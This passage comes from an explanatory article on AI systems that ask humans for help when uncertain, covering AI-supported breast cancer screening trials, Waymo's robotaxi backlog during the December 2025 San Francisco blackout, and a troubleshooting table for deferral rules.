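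Studies in working screening programmes are stronger evidence that AI can help, but they test different ways of using it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 80,033 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that reading with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for double reading, and reduced reading work by 44.3%. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. It sorted exams by risk instead of by its own uncertainty, and a person read every exam.

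The German PRAIM study followed 463,094 women in routine screening. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar. The same review reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and cut the workload by 33.5%. None of these studies tested the rule that Verboom's team simulated, so its effect in a working clinic is still unknown.

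### When many systems ask at once

The scans that a hospital's system is uncertain about arrive more or less independently, but one unusual event can make a whole fleet of identical cars uncertain at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, describes how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

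*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) shows the scale of the disruption, using figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. Some press reports wrongly described these stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overwhelmed, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

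Average demand is a poor predictor of such a backlog. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose each of the 829 cars asks one question and each answer takes a minute. Spread evenly over 11 hours, these questions would keep fewer than two operators busy. If all the cars asked at once, even 70 operators with nothing else to do would need about 12 minutes to answer them all.

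The backlog can also make itself worse, because a car that stops to ask may block others. Each request may have been sensible by itself, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and that remote assistance may struggle with this if it treats each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

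Most of the questions were also nearly the same, so one answer could have settled many of them. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's director of product management told city officials that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars needn't ask at each dark signal. But a mistaken message would also reach every car. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

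A fix for dark traffic signals doesn't cover every event that affects many cars. KQED (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. A fleet test should therefore simulate several kinds of event, with every affected system asking for help at once and some staff unavailable. SFMTA wants companies to rehearse their emergency plans with public agencies and to update them as their fleets grow.

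### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors on the planted cases | All the hypotheses rely on the same feature | Train hypotheses to differ, or label some conflict cases |
| Many questions about unfamiliar cases on which the rules agree | The score measures distance instead of disagreement | Choose another representation of uncertainty |
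| Questions come only after the mistake | The system's features leave out what matters | Vary that feature in training, or give the asking rule the raw observations |
| Results no better than asking at random | The score is unrelated to the errors that matter | Replace the score before adjusting its threshold |
| Questions stop, but spot checks still find errors | The right rule is missing from the hypothesis class | Widen the class and keep checking confident answers |
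| The same question keeps coming back | The system doesn't store the answers, or the uncertainty is aleatoric | Save the answers, and estimate the noise separately |
| Good calibration overall, with errors concentrated in one group | Averages hide the group | Measure risk and calibration for each kind of case |
| People often get the referred cases wrong | Those cases are hard for people as well | Compare human and system accuracy on them, then change the rule for deferring |
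| People approve suggestions that the tester made wrong on purpose | They are tired or have stopped checking | Cut needless questions, shorten shifts, and collect some answers before showing the suggestion |
| Short waits on average but very long ones in an emergency | One event makes many systems ask together | Share answers between systems, add reserve staff, and plan a safe way to wait |
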